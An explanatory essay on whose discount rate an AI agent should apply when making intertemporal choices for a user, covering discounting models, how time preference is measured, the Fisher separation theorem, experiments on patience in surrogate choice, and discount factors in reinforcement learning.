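# Whose discount rate an AI agent should apply when it acts for someone else

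## What a discount rate is, and when an agent has to choose one

A discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts in a decision because it comes later. People apply one, knowingly or not, when they decide whether to spend or save, or whether to buy a cheaper refrigerator or one that uses less electricity. Economists call these intertemporal choices. The Scottish economist John Rae made them a distinct topic in 1834, according to *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a survey by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002). Most research since then concerns people who choose for themselves.

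A further problem arises when one party chooses for another, because the two may weigh the future differently. Trustees, parents and financial advisers have long faced this problem. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person with some independence, now face it too. They can pay bills, move money and make financial decisions, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026). The person an agent acts for is its principal, who is usually the user in a consumer product. An agent that trades a sooner benefit against a later one applies some discount rate, even if nobody chose that rate deliberately.

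Plenty of useful work for a user involves no trade between having money sooner and having more later. Three large American banks hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), and agents could move that money to accounts that pay better. If the new account is as safe and gives the same access, the customer has at least as much money at every date, so the agent can judge the move a good one without a discount rate. The agent does need a discount rate if the customer must lock the money up for a year to get the higher interest rate.

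Suppose an agent can accept $1,000 for its user now or $1,200 in a year. Assume that the later payment is certain, that prices will not change, and that the user will be no richer or poorer by then. The extra $200 is 20% of $1,000, so the agent will wait if its discount rate is below 20% a year and take the money now if it is higher. Users can already ask a chatbot this kind of question, and researchers put hundreds of versions of it to Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026).

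### Rates, factors and the shape of discounting

The discount factor is the weight of a benefit one year away relative to the same benefit now. If the yearly discount rate is r, the factor is 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 20% gives 0.833 and a rate of 5% gives 0.952. Some economists, including Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) in *Measuring Time Preferences*, instead define the rate as minus the natural logarithm of the factor. On that definition, the break-even rate in the example is 18.2% rather than 20%. The gap between the two definitions is negligible at low rates but grows as rates rise.

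Pure time preference is narrower than discounting. It means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, apart from any risk of losing it, inflation or change in the person's wealth. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" to cover every reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" to mean preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Utility here means roughly how well off the person is at a given moment.

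A single factor covers a delay of one year. For longer delays, an agent needs a discount function, D(t), which gives the weight of a benefit t years away. The value of a plan is the sum, over all years, of D(t) times the utility the plan gives in year t. Three shapes of D(t) are the most common in the literature.

Exponential discounting gives a benefit t years away a weight of D(t) = δ^t, where δ is the yearly discount factor. At 5% a year, a benefit ten years away has a weight of 0.61. Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937 and described its central assumption as completely arbitrary, but economists adopted it almost at once. It is convenient because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so an agent never reverses a plan merely because time passes. Cohen and colleagues point out that it is the only model with this property among those whose weights depend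 only on delay.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. A common form is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. With k = 0.2 per year, a benefit one year away has a weight of 0.833, the same as under a 20% exponential rate. A benefit ten years away has about twice its exponential weight.

The β–δ model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, produces a similar pattern more simply. It gives the present a weight of 1 and a period t steps away a weight of βδ^t, with β below 1. β captures present bias, the extra weight people put on now over all later times. Cohen and colleagues report one estimate, based on household savings and borrowing, that put β at 0.50 and δ at 0.96. With those values, a benefit a year away counts for a little under half as much as the same benefit now.

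| Discount function | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 10 years | Rate over the 1st year | Rate over the 10th year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 20% a year | 0.83 | 0.16 | 20% | 20% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 20% | 7% |
| β–δ, β = 0.50, δ = 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 108% | 4% |

The shape of the discount function matters to an agent. Suppose it learns from one-year choices that its user discounts at 20%, and then applies that rate to a pension. If the user discounts hyperbolically, the agent gives money ten years away about half the weight that the user would. A person with hyperbolic or β–δ discounting may also plan to wait for a larger reward and then change their mind as a smaller, earlier one comes close, which an exponential discounter never does.

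### How researchers measure a rate

The basic way to measure a discount rate is to offer people a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. In a 1999 experiment described in Science of Behavior Change's *Multiple Price List* (2017), Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams asked subjects whether they preferred $100 at one date or $100 plus x dollars at a later one. If the delay is one day, a subject who takes the $100 has a daily discount rate above x%, and one who waits has a rate of x% or less.

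One answer gives only a bound on a person's rate, so researchers ask a series of questions called a multiple price list. In a Danish version, the sooner payment was always 3,000 kroner, roughly $450, and the later payment rose over ten rows, from a yearly return of 5% to one of 50%. Most people start by taking the sooner payment and switch to waiting at some row, so their rate lies between the returns on that row and the one before it. In the running example, the list would hold the sooner sum at $1,000 and raise the later one in steps of $50. A user who refuses to wait for $1,350 but agrees to wait for $1,400 has a yearly rate between 35% and 40%. An earlier Danish study of the same kind found a mean rate of 28.1% over delays of six months to three years.

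Researchers also present the pairs one at a time in random order, or ask people to name the later sum that would be as good as the sooner one. Results differ somewhat between these methods, although they should agree. Cohen and colleagues cite a comparison in which price lists produced higher required returns than asking people to name the sum. Part of any measured rate therefore comes from how the researcher asked.

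Ordinary purchases provide similar information, and an agent with access to a user's purchase history may find it easier to get than answers to a questionnaire. Frederick and colleagues describe an efficient appliance that costs $100 more than a less efficient one and saves $20 of electricity a year for ten years. A buyer who finds the two models equally attractive has an implied discount rate of 15.1%, because at that rate ten yearly savings of $20 are worth $100 today. Actual purchases imply rates of 17–20% for air conditioners and 45–300% for refrigerators, where the estimate depends on the electricity prices the researcher assumed. An agent would be unwise to treat any one of these figures as a fixed trait of the buyer.

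### Three candidate rates

Suppose the user in the example is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,400 in a year. The agent then has at least three rates to choose from.

The revealed rate is the discount rate that best explains the user's choices, here 40%. An agent that uses it does what the user would probably have done.

The agent's own rate is the one it applies when nobody has told it which to use. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, designers set a discount factor for training. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares discounting across several fields, attributes this mostly to computational convenience. A language model may have no such explicit setting for the advice it gives, but researchers can still estimate a rate by making it choose between sooner and later rewards, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large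 Language Model* (2026) does. The example assumes that the agent's own rate is 1%.

The normative rate is the rate the principal ought to have, according to some argument, whatever the principal chooses. Ethicists disagree about whether pure time preference is ever justified, so there are several candidate rates. The example uses 5%.

| Rate the agent applies | Value today of $1,200 in a year | What the agent does |
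|---|---|---|
| Revealed rate, 40% | $857 | Takes $1,000 now |
| Agent's own rate, 1% | $1,188 | Waits |
| Normative rate, 5% | $1,143 | Waits |

All three percentages are illustrative. Waiting costs the user $143 in today's money at the revealed rate, while taking the $1,000 costs the same amount at the normative rate. For many offers, the choice of rate would not matter. Waiting is better at all three rates if the later sum is $1,500, and taking the $1,000 is better at all three if it is $1,005. The rates conflict when the later sum is between $1,010 and $1,400.

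### When nobody's time preference matters

Sometimes the agent can ignore all three. Irving Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930) shows why with the example of a landowner who can use a plot as a mine, a farm or a forest. The mine would pay $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it ran out after ten years. The farm would pay $450 a year forever. The forest would pay nothing for two years and then a rising income that settles at $500 a year. At a market interest rate of 5%, the mine is worth $9,110 today, the farm $9,000 and the forest $8,820.

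A landowner who wants a steady income does better with the mine than with the farm. By lending out part of the mine's early income at 5%, the owner can live on $455.50 a year forever, which is $5.50 a year more than the farm provides. An owner who prefers the forest's pattern of income can likewise copy it from the mine's proceeds and end up with more. The best project is the one with the highest value at the market rate, and the owner's patience affects only how much to borrow or lend afterwards. Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem.

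The same reasoning applies to the $1,200. If the user can borrow at 5%, the agent can accept the later payment and the user can borrow $1,143 against it today, then repay the loan when the $1,200 arrives. That gives the user $143 more today than the immediate offer would. Accepting the later payment is therefore better however impatient the user is, and the agent doesn't need to know the user's discount rate. But the agent does have to arrange or at least suggest the loan, because otherwise an impatient user would wait a year for money they wanted now.

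At a borrowing rate of 25%, the user can raise only $960, less than the $1,000 on offer. A patient user should now wait and an impatient one should take the $1,000, so the agent again has to choose whose rate to use. Fisher recognized this limit, noting that a person whose whole wealth is young forest, and who cannot mortgage it, may have to give some of it up to eat, however valuable the trees will be.

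Real users face one rate when they save and a higher one when they borrow. The economist Jack Hirshleifer concluded in 1958 that the market-value test fails in that situation. Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *Investment decisions reconsidered*, proved that an option is still best for everyone, whatever their income or time preference, if it is worth the most at every combination of the saving and borrowing rates over its life. A one-year choice requires checking only the two rates. If the user saves at 4% and borrows at 15%, the $1,200 is worth $1,154 and $1,043 respectively. Both exceed $1,000, so the agent should wait. If the user borrows at 25%, the two values fall on either side of $1,000 and the test is inconclusive. In general, this happens when the break-even rate lies between the user's saving and borrowing rates. The number of combinations doubles with each added year, but a program can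 check them easily.

Savings can serve the same purpose as a low-interest loan. A user with several thousand dollars saved at 4% can spend $1,000 of it today, wait a year for the $1,200, and use that to refill the account, unless they need the savings for emergencies. An agent with access to the account can recognize this option, but people often don't reason this way. Frederick and colleagues note that the rates researchers infer from choices about money are far above market interest rates, and that limited access to credit cannot explain why someone with money in the bank would take $100 today over $150 in a year.

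So for money, the choice among the three rates probably matters most to users who have little saved and can borrow only at high interest rates. Some evidence suggests that such people also have the highest revealed rates. In Jerry Hausman's 1979 study of air conditioners, households with incomes under $10,000 had an implied rate of 39%, against 8.9% for those earning $25,000 to $35,000. A later study of a hypothetical energy-saving device found no significant effect of income, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

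The separation result does not apply to things that people cannot borrow against. For example, nobody can borrow a week without back pain now and repay it with two such weeks next year. An agent that schedules physiotherapy, or decides whether its user should fill in a tedious form tonight or on Sunday, therefore has no market rate to use. (Money helps a little, since the user can pay someone else to fill in the form.) The agent also cannot safely use the rate implied by the user's financial choices. In one experiment described by Cohen and colleagues, people discounted chocolate much more steeply than money, and differences in one rate accounted for only 12% of the variation in the other.

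### Forecasts and preferences

The example left out risk, inflation and changes in income. In practice, an agent has to account for them. These are questions of fact, so the agent should forecast them as well as it can, no matter whose time preference it applies.

If there is a 5% chance that the payer will go bankrupt and pay nothing, the expected payment is $1,140. If prices rise by 3% over the year, that sum will buy what $1,107 buys today. If the user also expects to be spending 5% more by then, an extra dollar will do them less good. On the common assumption that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already spends, the later payment is worth $1,054. The Ramsey formula, a standard equation for social discount rates, combines this last adjustment with pure time preference. Together, the three corrections lower the break-even rate for pure time preference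 from 20% to about 5.4%. If the agent's own rate of 1% and the normative rate of 5% are both rates of pure time preference, waiting is still better at either rate, but at 5% it is better by only $4.

An agent may well know these facts better than its user. If the user wants the money now only because they doubt that the payer will pay later, and the agent has sound evidence that the payer will, then by waiting the agent corrects for the user's doubt without overriding their time preference. Beliefs of this kind seem to play a large part in ordinary impatience. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group a choice between 100 Dutch florins now and 110 in a month, and 82% took the money now. They offered another group a choice between a 50% chance of 100 florins now and a 50% chance of 110 in a month, and only 39% chose the immediate option. One plausible reading is that people value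 immediate money partly for its certainty.

Economists from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk onward have suggested that people neglect their future wants because they picture them poorly. If so, some apparent time preference is a failure of foresight, and it is debatable whether an agent should respect it as a taste or correct it as a mistaken forecast.

Discount rates inferred from choices about money usually reflect all of these factors. In a 1989 study, subjects who had lived through three-digit inflation had to imagine that the institute owing them money was temporarily short of funds. Their yearly discount rates ranged from 9% to 60%. Frederick and colleagues, reviewing the study, conclude that risk, inflation and expected wealth might explain those rates entirely, without any pure time preference.

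An agent counts risk, inflation and growth in spending twice if it adjusts a later payment for them and then applies a discount rate that already reflects them. Suppose the user's 40% rate includes all three, as described above. The user's pure time preference is then only about 23%, and this is the rate to compare with the agent's own rate and the normative one. If the agent adjusts the later payment and still applies the full 40%, it will value $1,500 in a year at $941 today and turn it down in favor of $1,000 now. The user would have accepted the $1,500, because they are willing to wait a year for anything above $1,400.

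## How patiently people choose for others

People chose between sooner and later outcomes for one another long before AI agents did, so their behavior is an obvious place to look for a standard. In a surrogate choice, one person chooses and another receives the outcome. American financial advisers make such choices for roughly $30 trillion of household assets, according to Agranov, Echenique and Saito's *I Choose For You* (2026).

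A common claim is that people are more patient when choosing for others than for themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling hinted at this in 1984 when he listed having friends order each other's lunches as a way to overcome poor self-control. A friend who won't eat the dessert is presumably less tempted by it. If the claim is right, many human surrogates already apply a lower discount rate than the people they choose for, and an AI agent that imitated them would do the same.

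Some studies of patience estimate how much a delay lowers the value of a benefit, while others isolate present bias, the β of the β–δ model. Someone can show no present bias when choosing for a stranger and still be no more patient overall than when choosing for themselves, so evidence about present bias alone does not establish that people choose more patiently for others.

### Studies that support the claim

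In 2008 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Christopher Olivola and Kathleen Kennedy asked students to drink a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce, and told them that drinking more would help science more. Students who had to drink it that day agreed to two tablespoons, according to an article in Nautilus. Those deciding how much they would drink the following semester, or how much other students would drink, agreed to half a cup on average, about four times as much. Pronin concludes that people think of their future selves much as they think of other people. The experiment is only indirect evidence about patience, because the students weren't choosing between an earlier benefit and a later one. But the same researchers also asked about money, and *(Im)patience by Proxy* (de Oliveira and Jacobson, 2020) reports that people chose more patiently for others than for themselves.

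In *Discounting for You, Me and We*, Shapiro (2010) ran a field experiment with real payments among 176 members of a microfinance cooperative in Ahmedabad, India. Most had low incomes, and 87% were women. Participants chose between a sum of 10 to 100 rupees and a larger sum one or four weeks later. Each person made the same choices alone for themselves, alone for a randomly chosen partner, jointly with that partner, and jointly in a group of four.

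The average weekly discount factor was about 0.83, so 100 rupees a week away was worth about 83 rupees now. Shapiro calls this discounting extreme and trusts the comparison between conditions more. The weekly factor was about two percentage points higher when people chose for a partner and about four points higher in groups of four. The difference was largest when the sooner payment was immediate.

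That is a fairly small effect, and the evidence for it is weaker for partners than for groups. When Shapiro estimated a separate discount factor for each delay, the difference for partners was not consistently distinguishable from zero. It became significant only after Shapiro pooled the delays, which meant assuming exponential discounting. The experiment also gives little evidence that people choose more consistently for others than for themselves. About 35% of the choices people made for themselves changed when both payments moved further into the future, about equally often in each direction. The share was slightly lower for choices made for partners, but not significantly.

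Brain imaging suggests one reason why people might choose more patiently for others. In *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011) scanned people while they chose between sooner and later sums for themselves or for a stranger. When people chose for themselves, several brain areas that respond to reward were more active if one of the sums was available that day. The researchers saw no such difference when the money was for the stranger. They also report more patient choices for the stranger, but De Oliveira and Jacobson call this evidence mixed, and Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, note that the study found no overall difference in present bias.

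In a follow-up study, *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It*, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2013) scanned 30 volunteers who only watched somebody else choose. Reward areas again responded more to an immediate sum when the volunteer would receive it. A few other areas, including the precuneus, responded more to choices with an immediate option whoever would receive the money. So the brain responds to immediacy to some extent even when the money would go to a stranger. Neither study's scans measure how much waiting a person would accept for someone else, which can only be learned from the person's choices.

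Howard (2013), in *Discounting for Personal and Social Payments*, found that students discounted donations to charity at significantly lower rates than payments to themselves. Undergraduates at Ohio State University chose between $100 in one week and a larger sum in 14 weeks, once for themselves and once for a charity they had picked from a list of seven. Donations were anonymous, so students could not gain a tax deduction or a better reputation from them. The students also chose among lotteries, which allowed Howard to adjust for risk aversion. Without that adjustment, people who value each extra dollar less than the last would look more impatient than they are.

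Neither payment in Howard's experiment was immediate, so a preference for immediate money cannot explain the result. However, a charity is an odd stand-in for a person, because it can probably wait for a larger donation more easily than a student can wait for spending money. A donor who discounts the charity's income less may be taking this into account.

Kölle and Wenner provide the clearest evidence on present bias. Their 240 participants came to a laboratory in Cologne in three consecutive weeks to do a tedious task, encoding eight-letter strings as numbers. In week 1, participants divided about 50 tasks between weeks 2 and 3, once for themselves and once for another participant, at several exchange rates between sooner and later tasks. In week 2, they faced all the same choices again without a reminder of their earlier answers. Someone with present bias will shift work to week 3 in this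 second round, because the week 2 tasks are now due that day.

| Average number of tasks assigned to week 2 | Decided in week 1 | Decided in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For oneself | 23.85 | 22.73 |
| For another participant | 23.35 | 23.05 |

When the day came, participants cut their own immediate workload by 4.7%, a statistically significant change, and the other person's by 1.3%, which was not significant. The corresponding estimates of β, about 0.91 for oneself and 0.97 for others, differ significantly at the 5% level.

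Averaged over the two weeks, participants gave themselves and others almost exactly the same amount of sooner work, so the finding above is not evidence of greater patience in general. The experiment was not designed to measure δ, the part of discounting that applies equally to every period, so its estimates of δ are weak evidence. They are slightly lower for others than for oneself, which would mean less patience for others, but most are indistinguishable from 1.

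The difference in present bias was also not significant in another part of the experiment, where participants divided work between themselves and the other person, so giving the other person less meant doing more themselves. If they were present-biased only about their own work, they should have become less generous when both people had to work that same day. They did take on fewer tasks on the day than they had planned a week earlier (15.08 instead of 16.16). But they also cut their share when all the work was still a week away (14.98 instead of 15.62). This second cut was smaller, but not significantly so.

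### Studies that do not

Several experiments found that people were about as patient for others as for themselves. De Oliveira and Jacobson report this result for choices about money made for a spouse (Rong, Gnagey and Grijalva, 2018) and for a stranger (Rong, Grijalva, Lusk and Shaw, 2019). In an earlier draft, they describe the choices for spouses as slightly more patient, but not significantly so. Howard cites a 2005 study by Bjarne Robberstad in which people discounted their own health and other people's at roughly the same rate.

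Other experiments found the opposite of the common claim that people choose more patiently for others. In *Other People's Money*, Vlaev and colleagues had participants choose between smaller sooner rewards and larger later ones, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for an anonymous other participant. People were less patient with the other person's money, especially when they were less sure what to choose.

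De Oliveira and Jacobson also found that people chose less patiently for others than for themselves, in an experiment on scheduling tedious work. They recruited 220 subjects in pairs of friends. Each subject had to divide time spent copying dull passages between that day and a session six weeks later. They made ten such choices for themselves and ten for someone else, who was either their friend or a stranger. Depending on the choice, each minute of work avoided that day added between half a minute and four minutes to the later session. The researchers then drew one of the 20 choices at random and made everyone do the work it specified.

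When the choice is about work, being patient means doing more of it now. Half of the subjects chose without any information about the other person, and they assigned others 2.1 fewer minutes of work now than they assigned themselves (p < 0.01). The gap was 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 for strangers, but this difference was not significant. For strangers, the gap reached three or four minutes at the middle exchange rates. At an exchange rate of two later minutes for each minute avoided now, taking three minutes off a stranger's work today adds six minutes in six weeks, so the stranger does three more minutes of copying in total.

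These surrogates were not impatient in absolute terms. When each minute of work done now saved one minute later, subjects put about 39 of the 60 minutes in the first session, perhaps because they did not know how busy they would be in six weeks. A surrogate who gave a stranger a few minutes less in that session was closer to an even split. But on average the recipients would have chosen to do more of the work now, and de Oliveira and Jacobson treat the gap as a loss to them.

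The other half of the subjects rated their own patience on a five-point scale before reading the instructions. Each then saw the other person's rating just before choosing for them. With this information, the gap among friends fell from 1.35 minutes to about zero. De Oliveira and Jacobson conclude that surrogates mean well but wrongly believe that others are impatient, and that information can correct this belief when the surrogate knows the recipient.

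The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The change for friends was not statistically significant (p = 0.211), so the experiment does not show that the information had any effect. For strangers, the gap barely changed, from 2.83 minutes to 2.51. A gap can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. The versions also ran more than a year apart, with somewhat different students.

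The content of the ratings did not seem to matter either. Subjects who called themselves patient did not assign themselves significantly more work now, and surrogates did not assign them significantly more either. If the information helped, surrogates were probably not using it in the way the explanation requires. An agent that asks its user "Are you a patient person?" may also learn little about how the user wants to schedule a chore.

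### What changes when the choice costs the chooser money

In most of these experiments, the chooser gives up nothing when the other person waits. Agranov and colleagues call this a design with "no skin in the game" and argue that it gives people little reason to answer carefully unless they already care about the recipient. They compared it with their own design, in which benefiting the other person costs the chooser money. They recruited 300 American adults online in March 2025 and analyzed 267, after excluding those who repeatedly chose plainly worse options. One in five participants received a bonus based on one randomly drawn choice.

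Both methods start from the participant's own patience. A price list finds two payments that the participant likes equally. The median participant was indifferent between $16.50 today and $19.75 in seven days.

The costless method then involves only the other person's money. The chooser uses another price list to state what payment to the other person today would be as good as $19.75 to that person in seven days. If the answer is $18, the chooser discounts the other person's payment less than their own over the week, so the method classifies the chooser as more impatient for themselves.

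In the costly method, the chooser says how much money they would accept today in place of the other person getting $24.75 today, and how much in place of the other person getting about $29.63 in seven days. These payments are 1.5 times the $16.50 today and $19.75 in a week that the chooser treated as equally good for themselves in the first step. A chooser who is as patient for the other person as for themselves will give up the same amount in both questions. Giving up more for the delayed payment indicates more patience for the other person than for themselves, and giving up less indicates less.

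| Method and delay | More impatient for self | Same for both | More impatient for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costless, 7 days | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Costly, 7 days | 33% | 42% | 24% |
| Costless, 14 days | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Costly, 14 days | 28% | 43% | 29% |

Results from the costless method match the common claim that people choose more patiently for others. At both delays, significantly more people look impatient for themselves than for the other person. Under the costly method, the largest group treats the two alike. More people are impatient for themselves than for the other person at seven days (33% against 24%, p = 0.03), but the shares are practically equal at 14 days. The direct comparison therefore shows no consistent difference between choices for oneself and choices for someone else.

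The costly percentages leave out 31 people, 12% of the sample, whom Agranov and colleagues classify as selfish in choices about time. These participants repeatedly preferred even a minimal sum for themselves to any payment to the other person. The costless method cannot detect them. In their costless answers at seven days, 33% were more impatient for themselves, 37% were equally impatient for both and 30% were more impatient for the other person, a split not very different from everyone else's. Removing them hardly changes the costless results, so selfishness of this kind does not explain why the two methods disagree.

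The summary at the start of *I Choose For You* instead states that participants are on average *more* impatient when choosing for others. This comes from a model that Agranov and colleagues fitted to the costly answers. The model gives a daily discount factor of 0.98 for one's own money and 0.95 for the other person's, a difference significant at the 1% level. The same model fitted to the costless answers gives 0.98 for both.

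The results differ partly because the table counts people, while the model's estimate depends on the size of their answers. Someone who would give up $10 for an immediate payment to the other person and $9.50 for a delayed one counts the same in the table as someone who would give up $10 and $2. If the people who are more impatient for others have larger gaps, the average can show more impatience for others even when each side has the same number of people.

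This is probably not the whole explanation. When Agranov and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately, 41% of those who were impatient for both recipients were classified as more impatient for the other person. In the direct comparison, the share was never above 29%. The samples and cutoffs differ somewhat, but it seems that the model itself changes how some people are classified.

It does so by adding assumptions that the table does not need: exponential discounting and a particular shape for the value of money. It also uses the answers about lotteries and delays together. The model has no separate number for how much the chooser cares about the other person, so any general reluctance to give money away shows up as an attitude to risk or time. Some of the gap between 0.98 and 0.95 may be ordinary selfishness that the model records as impatience.

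Someone with exactly the fitted values would give up about $17 for the other person to get $24.75 today, but only about $11 for the other person to get $29.63 in a week. That would count as clearly more impatient for the other person. Only 24% of participants fit that description at the one-week delay, so the direct comparison is a safer guide to what most people do than the fitted values.

Agranov and colleagues prefer their own method partly because it better predicted answers to a question they had held back. But that question, like their method, asked participants to trade their own money against a payment to the other person, so the better prediction is not surprising.

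Which method is more relevant depends on the surrogate. A parent who pays for a child's education gives up money and also has to wait. A trustee usually gives up nothing when a beneficiary waits, and neither does an AI agent with no money of its own, so the question in which the chooser gives up nothing is closer to their position. But an answer that requires no sacrifice can reflect careful thought about the recipient or hardly any.

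### Proposed explanations

One explanation is that people feel less emotion about rewards they will not receive. If so, people should be more patient for others than for themselves, mainly when the sooner reward is immediate, and more patient for strangers than for friends. Shapiro's larger effects for immediate payments fit this explanation, as do the brain scans and Kölle and Wenner's finding of weaker present bias. Howard's result fits less well, because both payments were at least a week away. De Oliveira and Jacobson's results also fit less well, because their subjects put off more work when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves and, if anything, put off the most when choosing for strangers.

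Wrong beliefs about others could produce that pattern. A surrogate who tries to choose what the recipient would choose, but underestimates the recipient's patience, will choose too impatiently, and accurate information should close the gap. There is some evidence that people hold such beliefs. Without information, 34% of de Oliveira and Jacobson's subjects rated their friend as less patient than themselves and 22% as more patient. Deck and Jahedi (2015) found that people think others are more impatient than themselves, and Fedyk (2017) found that people expect more present bias in others than in themselves. In Fedyk's study, however, people's predictions were more accurate for others than for themselves, so the mistake may often be that people overestimate their own patience.

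The belief that other people are impatient cannot explain the studies in which people were more patient for others than for themselves. Someone choosing for another person, and wanting to please a recipient they thought was impatient, would take the money sooner.

Vlaev and colleagues propose that people become cautious when they do not know what another person wants, so a surrogate takes the sooner reward as a precaution. Surrogates should then choose less patiently the less they know about the recipient, which matches what Vlaev and colleagues found. The wrong-beliefs account makes a similar prediction, but a cautious surrogate need not be mistaken. If caution is the cause, learning more about the recipient should make the surrogate's choice more patient even if their best guess was already right.

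A paternalistic surrogate, by contrast, chooses what they think the recipient ought to have, so information about what the recipient wants should make no difference. If most people think patience is good for others, paternalistic surrogates would tend to choose patiently. In an experiment by Lusk, Marette and Norwood (2013), people sometimes picked a healthier snack for someone else than for themselves, which may be an example of paternalism. Whether anyone is entitled to choose this way is a separate moral question.

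Paternalism does not explain the results on work well. In an online survey by De Oliveira and Jacobson, people described putting off a task as less responsible. A paternalist with that view would have given others more work now, but their subjects gave others less. More than 92% of survey respondents applied the words "patient" and "impatient" to choices about money as an economist would, but they showed no clear pattern in applying them to choices about tasks. The different results for money and work may therefore concern two kinds of decision that look alike only in a model.

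The last explanation is that surrogates may just pick the larger amount because they don't have to endure the delay themselves. This predicts patient choices when choosing costs the surrogate nothing, and a weaker effect when it costs something. Agranov and colleagues' table fits the prediction reasonably well, since the share of people who look more impatient for themselves falls from 48% to 28% at 14 days under the costly method. But that method also makes the questions harder, because people must compare their own money with someone else's. Kölle and Wenner suggest that people may pay less attention to timing when they compare different kinds of outcome at once. The costly method could therefore be obscuring a real difference in patience, as well as removing one that appears only because the choice costs nothing.

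### Better judgment, indifference or error

In his lunch example, Schelling assumes that if a surrogate chooses more patiently than the recipient would, the surrogate has better judgment, because the surrogate is free of a temptation that the recipient would rather not feel. The weaker present bias in Kölle and Wenner's experiment is the best support for this view.

The averages in that experiment suggest a more modest benefit, though. Participants choosing for themselves assigned 23.85 tasks to the sooner date when they chose a week ahead, and 22.73 when they chose on the day. If surrogates had protected the recipient's earlier plan, they would also have assigned about 23.85 on the day, but they assigned 23.05, which is closer to what people gave themselves that day. Surrogates were consistent with their own earlier choices for the other person, but those choices already differed slightly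 from what people planned for themselves.

People can also seem patient when choosing for others because they are indifferent to the others' discomfort. In the ketchup experiment, students assigned others four times as much of a disgusting drink as they assigned themselves, probably because they gave less weight to other people's discomfort. Surrogates may give less weight to the discomfort of waiting for money in the same way. A surrogate who does not feel someone's need for money to pay a bill this week will choose badly for that person.

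A researcher could easily mistake indifference to another person for patience on their behalf. In *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for* (2024), a brain-imaging study, adolescents chose between an immediate reward for themselves and a delayed reward for themselves, a friend or a stranger. The length of the delay affected their choices least when the delayed reward was for a stranger, but they were also least willing to give up their own reward for a stranger. If a chooser hardly values a reward to begin with, it has little value to lose as the delay grows, so the small effect of delay need not reflect patience on the stranger's behalf.

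People are rarely indifferent when they choose for someone else, at least in the laboratory. Only three of de Oliveira and Jacobson's 220 subjects kept the default answer for every choice they made for another person. In Kölle and Wenner's experiment, 92% of choices for others responded sensibly to the exchange rate, compared with 95% of choices for oneself. People evidently paid attention to the size of the payoffs, but they may not have given full weight to the recipient's wish to have something sooner, since they could pick the larger total without thinking about the recipient.

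Ordinary error is a third possibility, and it can go in either direction. A surrogate who does not know that the recipient is short of cash will wait too long, and one who wrongly assumes that the recipient is impatient will not wait long enough. Shapiro found some indication that people who knew their partner made choices closer to those the partner would have made. That might be because they knew what the partner wanted, or because friends tend to have similar preferences, in which case a surrogate could apply their own rate and be right more often by luck. But a surrogate cannot count on similarity, since Agranov and colleagues found that people's patience with their own money told them almost nothing about their patience with someone else's.

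Researchers can compare a surrogate's choice with the recipient's own to see whether they differ, but they need other evidence about the recipient's interests to judge which is better. They could ask recipients, after both payment dates have passed, which payment they would rather have had. In the 2013 imaging study, Albrecht and colleagues gave the volunteers no way to say whether they liked the choices made for them, so the researchers could not tell from the scans whether an outcome was welcome. The recipient's answer may also depend on when the researcher asks. Someone who badly wanted $1,000 in January to pay bills may have forgotten those bills by the following January and be glad to receive $1,200.

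## The time preferences of AI systems and their effect on users

People who choose for others are influenced by their own feelings and by their guesses about what the recipient wants. An AI system's discount rate comes from its training, whether an engineer set it deliberately or it arose unplanned.

### Discount factors set by engineers

In reinforcement learning, the engineer chooses a discount factor, written γ (gamma), and the system learns by trial and error to maximize

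r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. This is exponential discounting, with one step of the task in place of one year.

Engineers usually set the discount factor γ below 1 for technical reasons that have little to do with anyone's time preference. If a task has no fixed end, the undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite, but the discounted sum can't exceed the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ. Many algorithms also learn by using their estimate of future reward at one step to correct their estimate at the step before. In the simplest case, a γ below 1 guarantees that errors shrink with repeated corrections, and a lower γ makes them shrink faster. Lowering γ to stabilize training therefore has the side effect of making the system give less weight to later rewards.

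The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers treat as a rough planning horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. How long that is depends on the length of a step, which engineers often choose for unrelated reasons. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 has learned to increase the money in its user's account, and must choose between $1,000 now and $1,200 in a year. If a step is a month, the later payment is worth $1,064 now, so the agent waits. If a step is a day, the same payment is worth $31 now, so the agent takes the $1,000. To get a rate of 5% a year with daily steps, the engineer would need a γ of about 0.99987, a horizon of about 20 years.

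This γ affects the user only if the reward tracks the user's benefits as they arrive. Developers also tune language models with reinforcement learning, but there each step is typically a fragment of text, and the reward typically comes at the end of an answer. A developer could set γ to 1 and still produce a chatbot that recommends spending now, if the people or programs grading its answers score that advice highly. So we cannot infer from γ what rate a chatbot applies to its user's money.

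### What language models choose when asked

A language model's time preferences come from its training text, in which people disagree about how patient to be, and from later tuning that rewards some answers over others. The simplest way to measure these preferences is to ask the model the same questions that researchers ask people.

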